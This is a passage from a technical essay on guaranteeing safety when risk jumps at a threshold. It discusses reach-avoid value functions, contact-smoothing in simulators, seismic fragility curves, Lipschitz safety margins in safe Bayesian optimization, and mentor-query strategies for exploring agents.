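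The usual value of a state is the best margin the controller can guarantee, counting both how far it gets into the target and how far it stays from the constraint. This value drops by 2 at x = 0.5, from about 0.5 just below that point to −1.5 at it. The new method multiplies each margin by γ^t, where t is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. Li, Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting value is Lipschitz if γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1. In the example, this condition requires γ to be below 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

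Multiplying by γ^t never changes a sign, so in theory the set of winning states is the same for every γ. The value is now smooth, but the controller still wins from 0.499 and fails from 0.5, so the chance of reaching the target under the worst disturbance still has the same jump.

In practice, a neural network approximates the value, and small errors matter more when the values are small. With γ = 0.99, the value at 0.499 is only about 0.0002. By direct calculation, a network that underestimates by 0.001 would wrongly reject winning states up to about 0.004 from the boundary. With γ = 0.9 it would reject those up to about 1.03 away, which is roughly 40% of the winning range. A small γ therefore makes the learned set too cautious, while a γ too close to 1 brings the discontinuity back. Earlier reach-avoid methods are too cautious unless γ rises towards 1 in stages during training. (Nakamura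 and colleagues' safety filter errs the other way under discounting, because it overlooks failures too many steps ahead.)

An error in the other direction would be dangerous. States from which the controller never reaches the target but never breaks the constraint have a value of exactly 0 in theory, so a network that overestimates their value by 0.001 would classify them as winning. Li, Lee and colleagues also simulate a path from each candidate state and use bounds on the dynamics to check that every nearby start reaches the target safely too. They built two such checks. In their simulations, every start sampled from the set that passed the less cautious check succeeded. The 50 flights with real drones also succeeded, after the researchers excluded crashes due to weak batteries and failed position sensors.

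### Slopes from simulators

Robot simulators smooth contact for a similar reason. A learning method uses the slope to determine which way to adjust an action, but a small change in a gripper's motion has no effect on a cup the gripper doesn't touch. The slope is zero until contact and then jumps.

Adding noise and averaging the outcomes is one way to get a slope. At the 3 mm threshold with τ = 0.05 mm, the average risk has a slope of 8 per millimetre. *Differentiable simulators* compute the derivative of each simulated outcome, but averaging these derivatives misses that slope. In any single run the patient either lives or dies, and a tiny change in size makes no difference, so every derivative is zero and so is their average. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes the general problem that averaging ordinary derivatives leaves out the contribution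 of the jumps.

Making the simulated jump slightly gradual doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose the simulator replaces the jump with a ramp 0.001 mm wide. Each random run has about a 0.8% chance of landing on the ramp, so there is a 45% chance that none of 100 runs does. In that case the estimated slope is exactly zero, with no variation between runs to suggest a problem. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) calls this empirical bias and warns that variance alone cannot reveal it. A designer who estimated L this way could conclude that the risk is constant where it actually changes steeply.

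A different estimator uses only the outcomes. It multiplies each outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise) by that run's random error, averages the products and divides by τ². With 100 runs, this gives about 8 per millimetre (standard error 1.2). Such estimators need no derivatives from the simulator, as *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) explains, but they can be much noisier when there are many variables.

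Researchers still dispute how much the bias matters for training. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, ask whether it is the main obstacle. They propose a simple test that switches estimators where the outcome isn't smooth. But they also report strong results on robot control tasks from a method that only stabilizes the variance, without trying to detect jumps. As with the simulated robot leg, good training results give little information about where a catastrophe begins.

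### Forces that act at a distance

Smoothing the final objective, the step-by-step dynamics or the detection of collisions generally produces different problems, as *Same Physics, Different Gradients* points out. Averaging the final result over noise in the gripper's position does not change the physics, so in each run the gripper either pushes the cup or misses it. Smoothing the dynamics changes the physics, so the gripper pushes the cup slightly before touching it.

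*Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) shows how a planner can exploit this. In its simplest example, a pusher has to slide an object to a goal. An earlier planning method found a plan that worked in the smoothed model by using the force at a distance, but failed under hard contact, where that force doesn't exist. The error is one-sided because the smoothed model only adds force. Each error is small, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

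Li and Chou show that correcting for the average error makes the slope zero or even negative for some inputs, and the slope was the reason for smoothing. They instead plan with the smoothed model, calculate how far the hard-contact system could deviate from it, and require the constraints to hold for every possible deviation.

Li and Chou compared the two methods in 1,000 simulated tasks in which two robot arms turned and moved a bucket. With the earlier method, 3.1% of runs broke a constraint, either because the arms collided or because the bucket fell off the table, although all the plans were safe in the smoothed model. Replanning during the run reduced this to 1.2%. With the error bound, no run broke a constraint, though zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The bound ignores errors in the object's mass and friction, and in a task where they also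 smoothed the shapes of the objects, the real path left the predicted range.

Even so, this smoothing is careful, because the planner computes slopes from the smooth model but still bases its safety claims on the hard one.

### Fragility curves and cliff-edge checks

For decades, engineers have assessed earthquake risk with smooth *fragility curves*, which give the probability that a structure fails at each level of ground shaking. A fragility curve usually looks much like the blurred threshold above, with the logarithm of ground acceleration in place of spot size.

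Engineers have good reasons to use a smooth curve. Nobody knows the exact strength of a particular chimney, so a step at one exact value would imply knowledge that engineers don't have. A smooth curve also combines easily with the frequency of earthquakes to give an expected number of failures per year, which is a sensible basis for deciding which building to strengthen first.

The nuclear industry's standard method keeps two sources of uncertainty apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimney's median capacity is 2 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a logarithmic scale, random variation between earthquakes has a spread of 0.2, and engineers' uncertainty about the median has a spread of 0.3. Engineers draw a separate curve for each level of confidence about the median, or merge both sources into a *composite* curve with a spread of √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36.

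| Curve | Probability of failure at 1 g |
|---|---|
| 5% confidence | practically 0 |
| 50% confidence | 0.03% |
| 95% confidence | 16% |
| Composite | 2.7% |

The composite figure of 2.7% is an average over possible chimneys, most of which would almost certainly survive. If nearly all the spread came from uncertainty about the median, the composite curve would look the same, but about one in 37 of the possible chimneys would almost certainly fall and the rest would almost certainly stand. Even the 95% curve would then show practically no risk at 1 g, so an analyst who looked only at the three confidence curves would miss the 2.7% risk.

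Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty aren't always easy to tell apart. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty *epistemic* if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and *aleatory* if not. Under this definition, a threshold that nobody can find without crossing it seems to count as aleatory, even though it is the same for everyone at every step. For the guarantee against catastrophe, it is more useful to ask whether the unknown quantity changes from step to step.

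Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, add that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In their example, wind gusts are random, but engineers estimate how strong they get from limited historical records, so the random part of the model is itself uncertain.

Regulators don't treat a smooth curve as proof that there is no cliff edge. For earthquakes, new designs should have a margin before any cliff edge under the IAEA's guide *SSG-89 Evaluation of Seismic Safety for Nuclear Installations*. A disproportionate effect from a small change in the analysis assumptions also counts as a cliff edge under the UK regulator's principles, and analysts are expected to identify the hazard level at which safety functions would be lost.

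Andonov, Tan and Nitta (2017), in *Cliff Edge Seismic Evaluation of Stack Structure Using Fragility Analysis*, did such a check for a chimney on the roof of a reactor building. They increased the sideways load on a computer model until something failed, and found that the chimney's shell gave way before the frame supporting it. They then drew fragility curves around the capacity they had found. They took the spread of the curves from experience with similar structures, not from the simulation, so the curves' smoothness largely reflects engineering judgement.

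Andonov and colleagues took the 10% point on the composite curve as a low estimate of the chimney's capacity and compared it with one and a half times the acceleration in the design earthquake. The capacity was 2.18 g against a required 1.70 g in one horizontal direction, and 1.82 g against 0.89 g in the other. They conclude that a somewhat stronger earthquake would not cause a disproportionate increase in risk.

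The chimney would still collapse in a strong enough earthquake. The check shows that this would take an earthquake well beyond the design earthquake, much as a mentor's buffer keeps an agent away from an edge, and this margin matters whether the smooth curve reflects random variation or ignorance. However, the criterion allows a failure probability of up to 10% at one and a half times the design earthquake. If a chimney only just met it, and the 10% came mainly from ignorance about the design, then 20 plants with the same chimney would share one unknown strength, and there would be about a one-in-ten chance that all 20 chimneys would fail in such an earthquake.

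## What can be done when the risk has jumps?

When risk jumps at a limit, an agent can measure how far it is from that limit instead of predicting the outcome. For example, a robot falls over when a slope passes some angle, but the slope's angle usually changes gradually from one spot to the next. The amount left before the limit is a *safety margin*, and a margin that changes gradually can support a guarantee even where the risk jumps. Where nobody can measure a margin, the agent still needs a mentor, but it can choose its questions better than the published algorithm does.

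### Certifying places by their margin

Suppose a delivery robot tips over at any tilt above 20°. At its current position the sensor reads 14°, with an error of at most 0.5°, and the tilt changes by at most 2° per metre. At a distance of d metres the tilt is then at most 14.5 + 2d degrees, so the robot can go anywhere within 2.75 metres without tipping over. In general, a place x is safe if

measured margin at x' − E − L ρ(x, x') ≥ 0

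where x' is the place of the measurement, E is the largest possible error and L is now the largest change in the margin per unit of distance. From any place it has certified, the robot can measure again and certify more.

The jump at 20° does no harm because the rule never uses the outcome. Small losses also don't add up over a long run, because every certified place is safe if L and E are right. The earlier bounds multiply the number of mistakes by the loss from each.

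This hinders the robot near the limit. If the measurements are exact and the tilt rises by 1° per metre, half the assumed maximum, each measurement certifies half of the remaining distance. After ten measurements, the robot has covered all but about a thousandth of the original distance. If the sensor can read 0.5° too high, the robot may get stuck where the true tilt is 19°.

*Safe Bayesian optimization* applies the same rule to the settings of a machine, with ρ as a distance between settings. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting in few tests, using a statistical model to choose each one. The safe version tests only settings that it has certified. The standard method, SafeOpt (2015), starts from the lowest value that is plausible under its model instead of subtracting E from a measurement.

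### What goes wrong in common practice

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) shows that this plausible range is a weak point. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process and assumes that the true value is no further from the model's estimate than β times the model's uncertainty. Choosing β correctly requires an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how complicated the function is relative to the model. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to find such a bound. As far as they know, every implementation had used a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

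They first checked how often β = 2 gives a wrong range. For each of 100 random functions, they simulated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements. On average, the true function left the range at one or more points in 27% of the sets. They then ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions and counted the runs that tested an unsafe setting. The last column shows how far the final setting's value got from the safety limit towards the best possible value.

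| Method | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound a quarter of the true norm | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound twice the true norm | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
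| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt loses its safety guarantee if the user guesses the norm too low, and it often can't explore at all if the guess is too high. Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which certifies settings only with the rule above. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to test next, but a bad model can only waste tests.

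These simulations have one adjustable setting, and L came from the true function, whose steepest slope they calculated on a fine grid and multiplied by 1.1. A real user doesn't know the true function and, as they point out, can't estimate L from tests, because those tests would already have to be safe. They argue that engineers can at least judge a maximum rate of change, whereas hardly anyone can judge an RKHS norm. That seems right, but a wrong L is just as dangerous as a wrong β. If the designer of the delivery robot assumed 1° per metre instead of 2°, the rule would certify places 5.5 metres away, where the tilt could be 25.5°.

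### A test on a real car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several limits at once and used it to tune the steering of a self-driving Opel Astra. Each test was one lap of a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights, and the car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On one straight, they also made the controller respond as if the car were a metre off course, and after that the car was not allowed to turn faster than 0.2 radians per second. The second limit rules out settings that follow the path closely in bends but make the car swerve from side to side on a straight.

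They scaled every setting to run from 0 to 1. For the distance from the path, they used L = 4 metres over a setting's full range when tuning one setting and L = 10 when tuning three. Suppose the car strays 0.5 metres from its path in one lap and the measurement error is at most 0.1 metres, as in their simulations. With L = 10, that lap certifies settings within (2 − 0.5 − 0.1)/10 = 0.14 of the current ones, provided the turning limit allows them too.

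The car stayed within both limits for 15 laps with one setting and for 13 laps with three. Its tracking score improved by 70% in the first experiment and by another 28% in the second.

This shows that the method is practical, but it is weak evidence of safety, because 28 laps without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10% per lap. In simulations, an older method based on SafeOpt had no violations either, so the comparison doesn't show that the new one is safer. L came from expert judgement and simulations. A communication fault also sent false measurements to the algorithm during the test. The car stayed within its limits, but the proof covers such a fault only if the false values are within the assumed error.

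### Moving between certified places

Unlike a machine that can switch directly from one setting to another, a robot has to cross the ground in between. Suppose the delivery robot checks only its stopping points, which are 1 metre apart, and the tilt is a safe 19.5° at two neighbouring ones. Halfway between them, the tilt could be 19.5° + 2°/m × 0.5 m = 20.5°, which would tip the robot over.

The halfway point is the worst case. At s metres from one stop and 1 − s from the other, the tilt can exceed 19.5° by at most the smaller of 2s and 2(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, therefore lower the limit used for planning by

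L × (longest step) / 2

For the delivery robot this is 2 × 1/2 = 1°, so it should stop only where the tilt is at most 19°. With steps of 10 cm, the correction shrinks to 0.1°. It assumes that the robot moves in a straight line, because on a curved route it can be more than half a step from both ends. (A robot that stays within the 2.75 metres certified by one measurement doesn't need the correction, since the rule covers every point there.)

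The correction is useful only if steps are short compared with the width of the hazard. In the terrain that Shinde and colleagues simulated, each hazard has a cost that must stay below 4, and a single hazard exceeds this limit only within half a unit of its centre. If the cost at the centre is 10, it changes by up to about 20 per unit of distance. For steps of half a unit, the correction would be about 5, which exceeds the limit.

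Their main concern is a robot that may skid and end up somewhere it did not intend. On a grid where each move went as planned only 35% of the time, their method reached the goal without breaking the limit in all 80 trials, while an earlier method that ignores skidding broke it in 65% of trials. When positions could vary continuously, their method broke the limit in 6.82% of runs and the earlier one in 49.8%, over 425 runs each. In this continuous version, they rely on the range of a Gaussian process with a fixed β instead of applying the Lipschitz rule to each place. Fiedler and colleagues warn about this practice, but the paper attributes the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen model parameters.

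A robot must also be able to get back, because a hollow can be safe to enter but impossible to leave. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) study a robot that moves predictably on a finite map. Their method lets the robot visit a place only if the place passes the margin rule and the robot can reach it and return through other certified places.

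Murali and colleagues allow for sensor noise with no upper limit, so no fixed E exists. They average the readings taken near each place and calculate an allowance for the error of that average. Suppose there are 1,000 places, the noise scale τ is 0.5°, the tilt changes by at most 2° per metre and the average includes readings from up to 0.1 metres away. To keep the chance of any wrong allowance in the whole run below 1%, the allowance must be 3.7° for a single reading and 0.47° for the average of a hundred. More readings cannot bring it below 0.2°, because the tilt can differ by that much 0.1 metres away. They report that on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data their method broke no limit and found nearly three times as many safe places as one using Gaussian processes.

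### When a margin does not help

The margin rule requires a known limit. If no doctor knows at what size a spot becomes dangerous, measuring it to a thousandth of a millimetre does not show how much margin is left.

The margin must also change gradually. In a nuclear power plant, the temperature of the fuel tubes is a poor margin because it jumps when a film of steam forms. The gap between the actual and critical heating rates is better because it shrinks smoothly to zero. Choosing the right margin takes the same knowledge of the hazard as designing a good distance metric.

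Shinde and colleagues faced this problem with a robot arm that had to push containers aside without tipping them too far. A container's tilt is zero until the arm touches it, and the container falls once it passes its balance point. They assume that the tilt is Lipschitz only within the safe range, and they add a cost for being close to a container, so that the measured quantity starts rising before contact. In 55 simulated trials, their method broke the limit 3.64% of the time or never, depending on how much randomness it assumed, while a version that ignored randomness broke it about half the time. Their simulated terrain also has a jump, because each hazard's cost drops to zero at a fixed distance from the hazard. The Lipschitz assumption is therefore false there, though a jump that far below the limit may do little harm.

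A jump in the margin is manageable if someone knows how large it can be. Suppose kerbs can add up to 3° to the delivery robot's tilt, but nobody knows where they are. Allowing for this gives 14.5 + 3 + 2d ≤ 20, so the robot can still go 1.25 metres. If the margin left after measurement error were less than 3°, it could not move at all.

If the agent learns only whether something failed, it has no margin to subtract from. A robot that climbed a ramp without tipping over may have had 10° to spare or a tenth of a degree. The robot can estimate its chance of failure only by repeating the climb. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Even then, the risk could jump to a deadly level on the next ramp.

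Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, explain why some such assumption is hard to avoid. They consider an agent that may act only inside a zone it knows to be safe. They prove that once this zone is as large as the agent's current knowledge allows, the agent can widen it only by ruling out some possible result of an action outside it. All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so they argue, without a formal proof, that it needs some form of continuity to draw conclusions about actions outside. A known physical law could also do this. For example, a car that measures its tyres' grip at 10 m/s can calculate its stopping distance at 30 m/s if grip does not depend on speed. Answers from a mentor can also settle some cases without any Lipschitz assumption.

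### Asking where past answers leave doubt

The agent can ask the mentor whenever the policies that fit all the mentor's past answers disagree about the current state, rather than when the state is far from known ones. If the policies all agree, the agent already knows the right action, because the mentor's own policy is one of them.

For a mentor who drives up every ramp below some slope and takes a detour around every steeper one, this is the rule described earlier. The agent asks only about ramps in the gap between the known "drive" cases and the known "detour" cases, and it makes no mistakes however large the jump. One can count its questions as follows:

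1. If the agent did not ask about a ramp, that ramp lay outside the gap. The gap therefore always lies between the two ramps closest to the switching point, one on each side, among all the ramps met so far.
2. The agent asks exactly when a new ramp is closer to the switching point than every earlier ramp on the same side.
3. If ramps come in random order, the k-th ramp on one side is the closest so far with probability 1/k.
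4. With N ramps on one side, the expected number of questions there is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58.

In a run of 100 million steps with the switching point in the middle, N is 50 million on each side. The total is 2 × 18.3 ≈ 37 questions, or roughly 2 ln T. It is smaller if the switching point is nearer to one end.

Guessing well is much less safe than asking. If the agent instead guessed that the mentor switches in the middle of the gap, and saw the mentor's action after every step, it would be wrong only about (ln T)/2 ≈ 9 times in 100 million steps. But if the risk of driving jumps by 0.2 and about half of those errors are on the dangerous side, its probability of survival would be about 40%.

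This count assumes that the ramps arrive in random order. A robot that met steeper and steeper ramps would ask about every one of them until the mentor first took a detour. The count also depends on the number of coordinates. If the mentor considers both slope and wetness, and more of either can only make them more cautious, the boundary between driving and taking a detour is a curve instead of a point. If that curve runs diagonally across the range and all combinations are equally likely, the agent asks about 50,000 questions in 100 million steps, or 0.05% of steps, and again makes no mistakes.

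This approach depends on the assumed set of policies being right. Suppose the mentor also avoids ramps between 2.0° and 2.1°, because in this town those ramps cross an open drain. An agent that assumes a single switching point, and has seen the mentor drive up a 2.5° ramp, will take one of these ramps without asking and drive into the drain.

An agent that allows for such an interval must ask at nearly every step until it finds it, because the interval could lie between any two known ramps. If the interval covers 1% of the range, the agent finds it after about 100 questions and needs about 55 more to locate both ends. If it covers one part in 10 million, as in Plaut and colleagues' hidden interval, finding it takes about 10 million questions on average. If there is no interval, the agent never stops asking unless it knows a minimum width. If that minimum is 1% of the range, the agent can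 rule out an interval after about 200 questions.

### Good averages despite jumps

A designer could also accept the jumps and aim for good performance on average. Suppose the delivery robot uses a cutoff slope at each step, driving over ramps less steep than the cutoff and taking a detour around steeper ones. After each step, it learns the loss, from 0 to 1, that every possible cutoff would have given. As a function of the cutoff, this loss jumps at the slope of the ramp the robot has just met. Because the ramps have different slopes, the jumps are spread out.

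The robot can compare a million evenly spaced cutoffs, giving each one a weight that falls as its losses add up. By a standard result, the regret of this method against the best of N cutoffs is at most √(T ln N / 2) over T steps, which is about 26,000 for a million cutoffs and 100 million steps. The best possible cutoff might not be on the list, but the nearest one that is gives a different action only on ramps whose slopes lie between those two cutoffs, about 50 ramps in 100 million. The jumps therefore add very little to the regret, which is at most about 0.00026 per step in total.

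This argument could fail if the jumps always fell in the same place. A narrow range of good cutoffs might then lie between two cutoffs on the list at every step, and the robot would never find it.

Random states help in a similar way. Under σ-smoothness with a uniform baseline, a state falls within w of a given boundary with probability at most 2w/σ. When σ = 1, a learner that knows the boundary to within w = 0.0001, and is wrong only between its estimate and the true boundary, therefore errs on at most 0.01% of steps.

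That is excellent for predicting how a machine will behave, but it still allows 10,000 errors in 100 million steps. A total regret of 26,000 is also useless when the loss is a probability of catastrophe, because the total then has to be close to zero. The weighting method also needs to learn the loss each cutoff would have produced, but an agent in the mentor model never observes a payoff.

### Testing for a jump

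Before assuming that a quantity is Lipschitz, a designer can look for evidence against it by measuring the quantity at pairs of states a distance h apart, dividing each difference by h, and checking how the steepest slope changes as h shrinks. This slope never exceeds L if the quantity is Lipschitz with constant L, but it grows like J/h at a jump of size J.

The table gives the steepest slope that a well-placed pair would show. The smooth quantity rises by 1 per unit of distance. The ramp and the jump each add 0.2 to that quantity, the ramp over a width of 0.001 and the jump at a single point. The square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, behaves like the grazing foot.

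| Spacing h | Smooth | Square root | Narrow ramp | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 201 | 201 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 201 | 2,001 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 316 | 201 | 20,001 |

The ramp and the jump look the same until h is smaller than the width of the ramp. If the ramp is narrower than the familiarity threshold ε, the difference hardly affects the theorem's bound.

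Finding a jump takes few measurements if the designer searches in stages. On a range of length 1, a grid of 101 points has a spacing of 0.01. The designer then halves the steepest gap ten times, each time measuring the midpoint and keeping the steeper half. After 111 measurements the spacing is about 0.00001, and a jump of 0.2 shows up as a slope of about 20,000. With three coordinates, the initial grid alone needs about a million points.

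Measurement error limits what the test can find. If each reading may be off by 0.01, a constant quantity can appear to have a slope of 20 at a spacing of 0.001, and jumps smaller than about 0.04 can go unnoticed at any spacing. If the quantity is a probability, the designer has to estimate it from repeated trials. Near a risk of 50%, measuring the difference in risk between two states with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 trials at each state.

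Finite data can therefore show a steep change but cannot rule one out, because a dangerous interval narrower than the grid spacing can lie between two grid points without affecting either reading. If the designer knows that risk only rises with slope, however, a jump between two grid points can't be larger than the difference between their readings, apart from measurement error. For example, if no two neighbours differ by more than 0.01, no jump is larger than 0.01, though even jumps that small can add up to a large risk over a long run.

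The same limits apply to any L estimated from a grid. Menn and colleagues, for example, sensibly combined a grid of points with expert knowledge to set L in their simulations, but the steepest slope between grid points is only a lower bound on the true L.

For a real catastrophe, the readings on the dangerous side have to come from a simulator, a scale model or accident records, unless the designer tests a margin instead of the risk. A simulator that smooths contact forces over a millimetre will pass the test at every spacing below a millimetre, even if the real forces jump.
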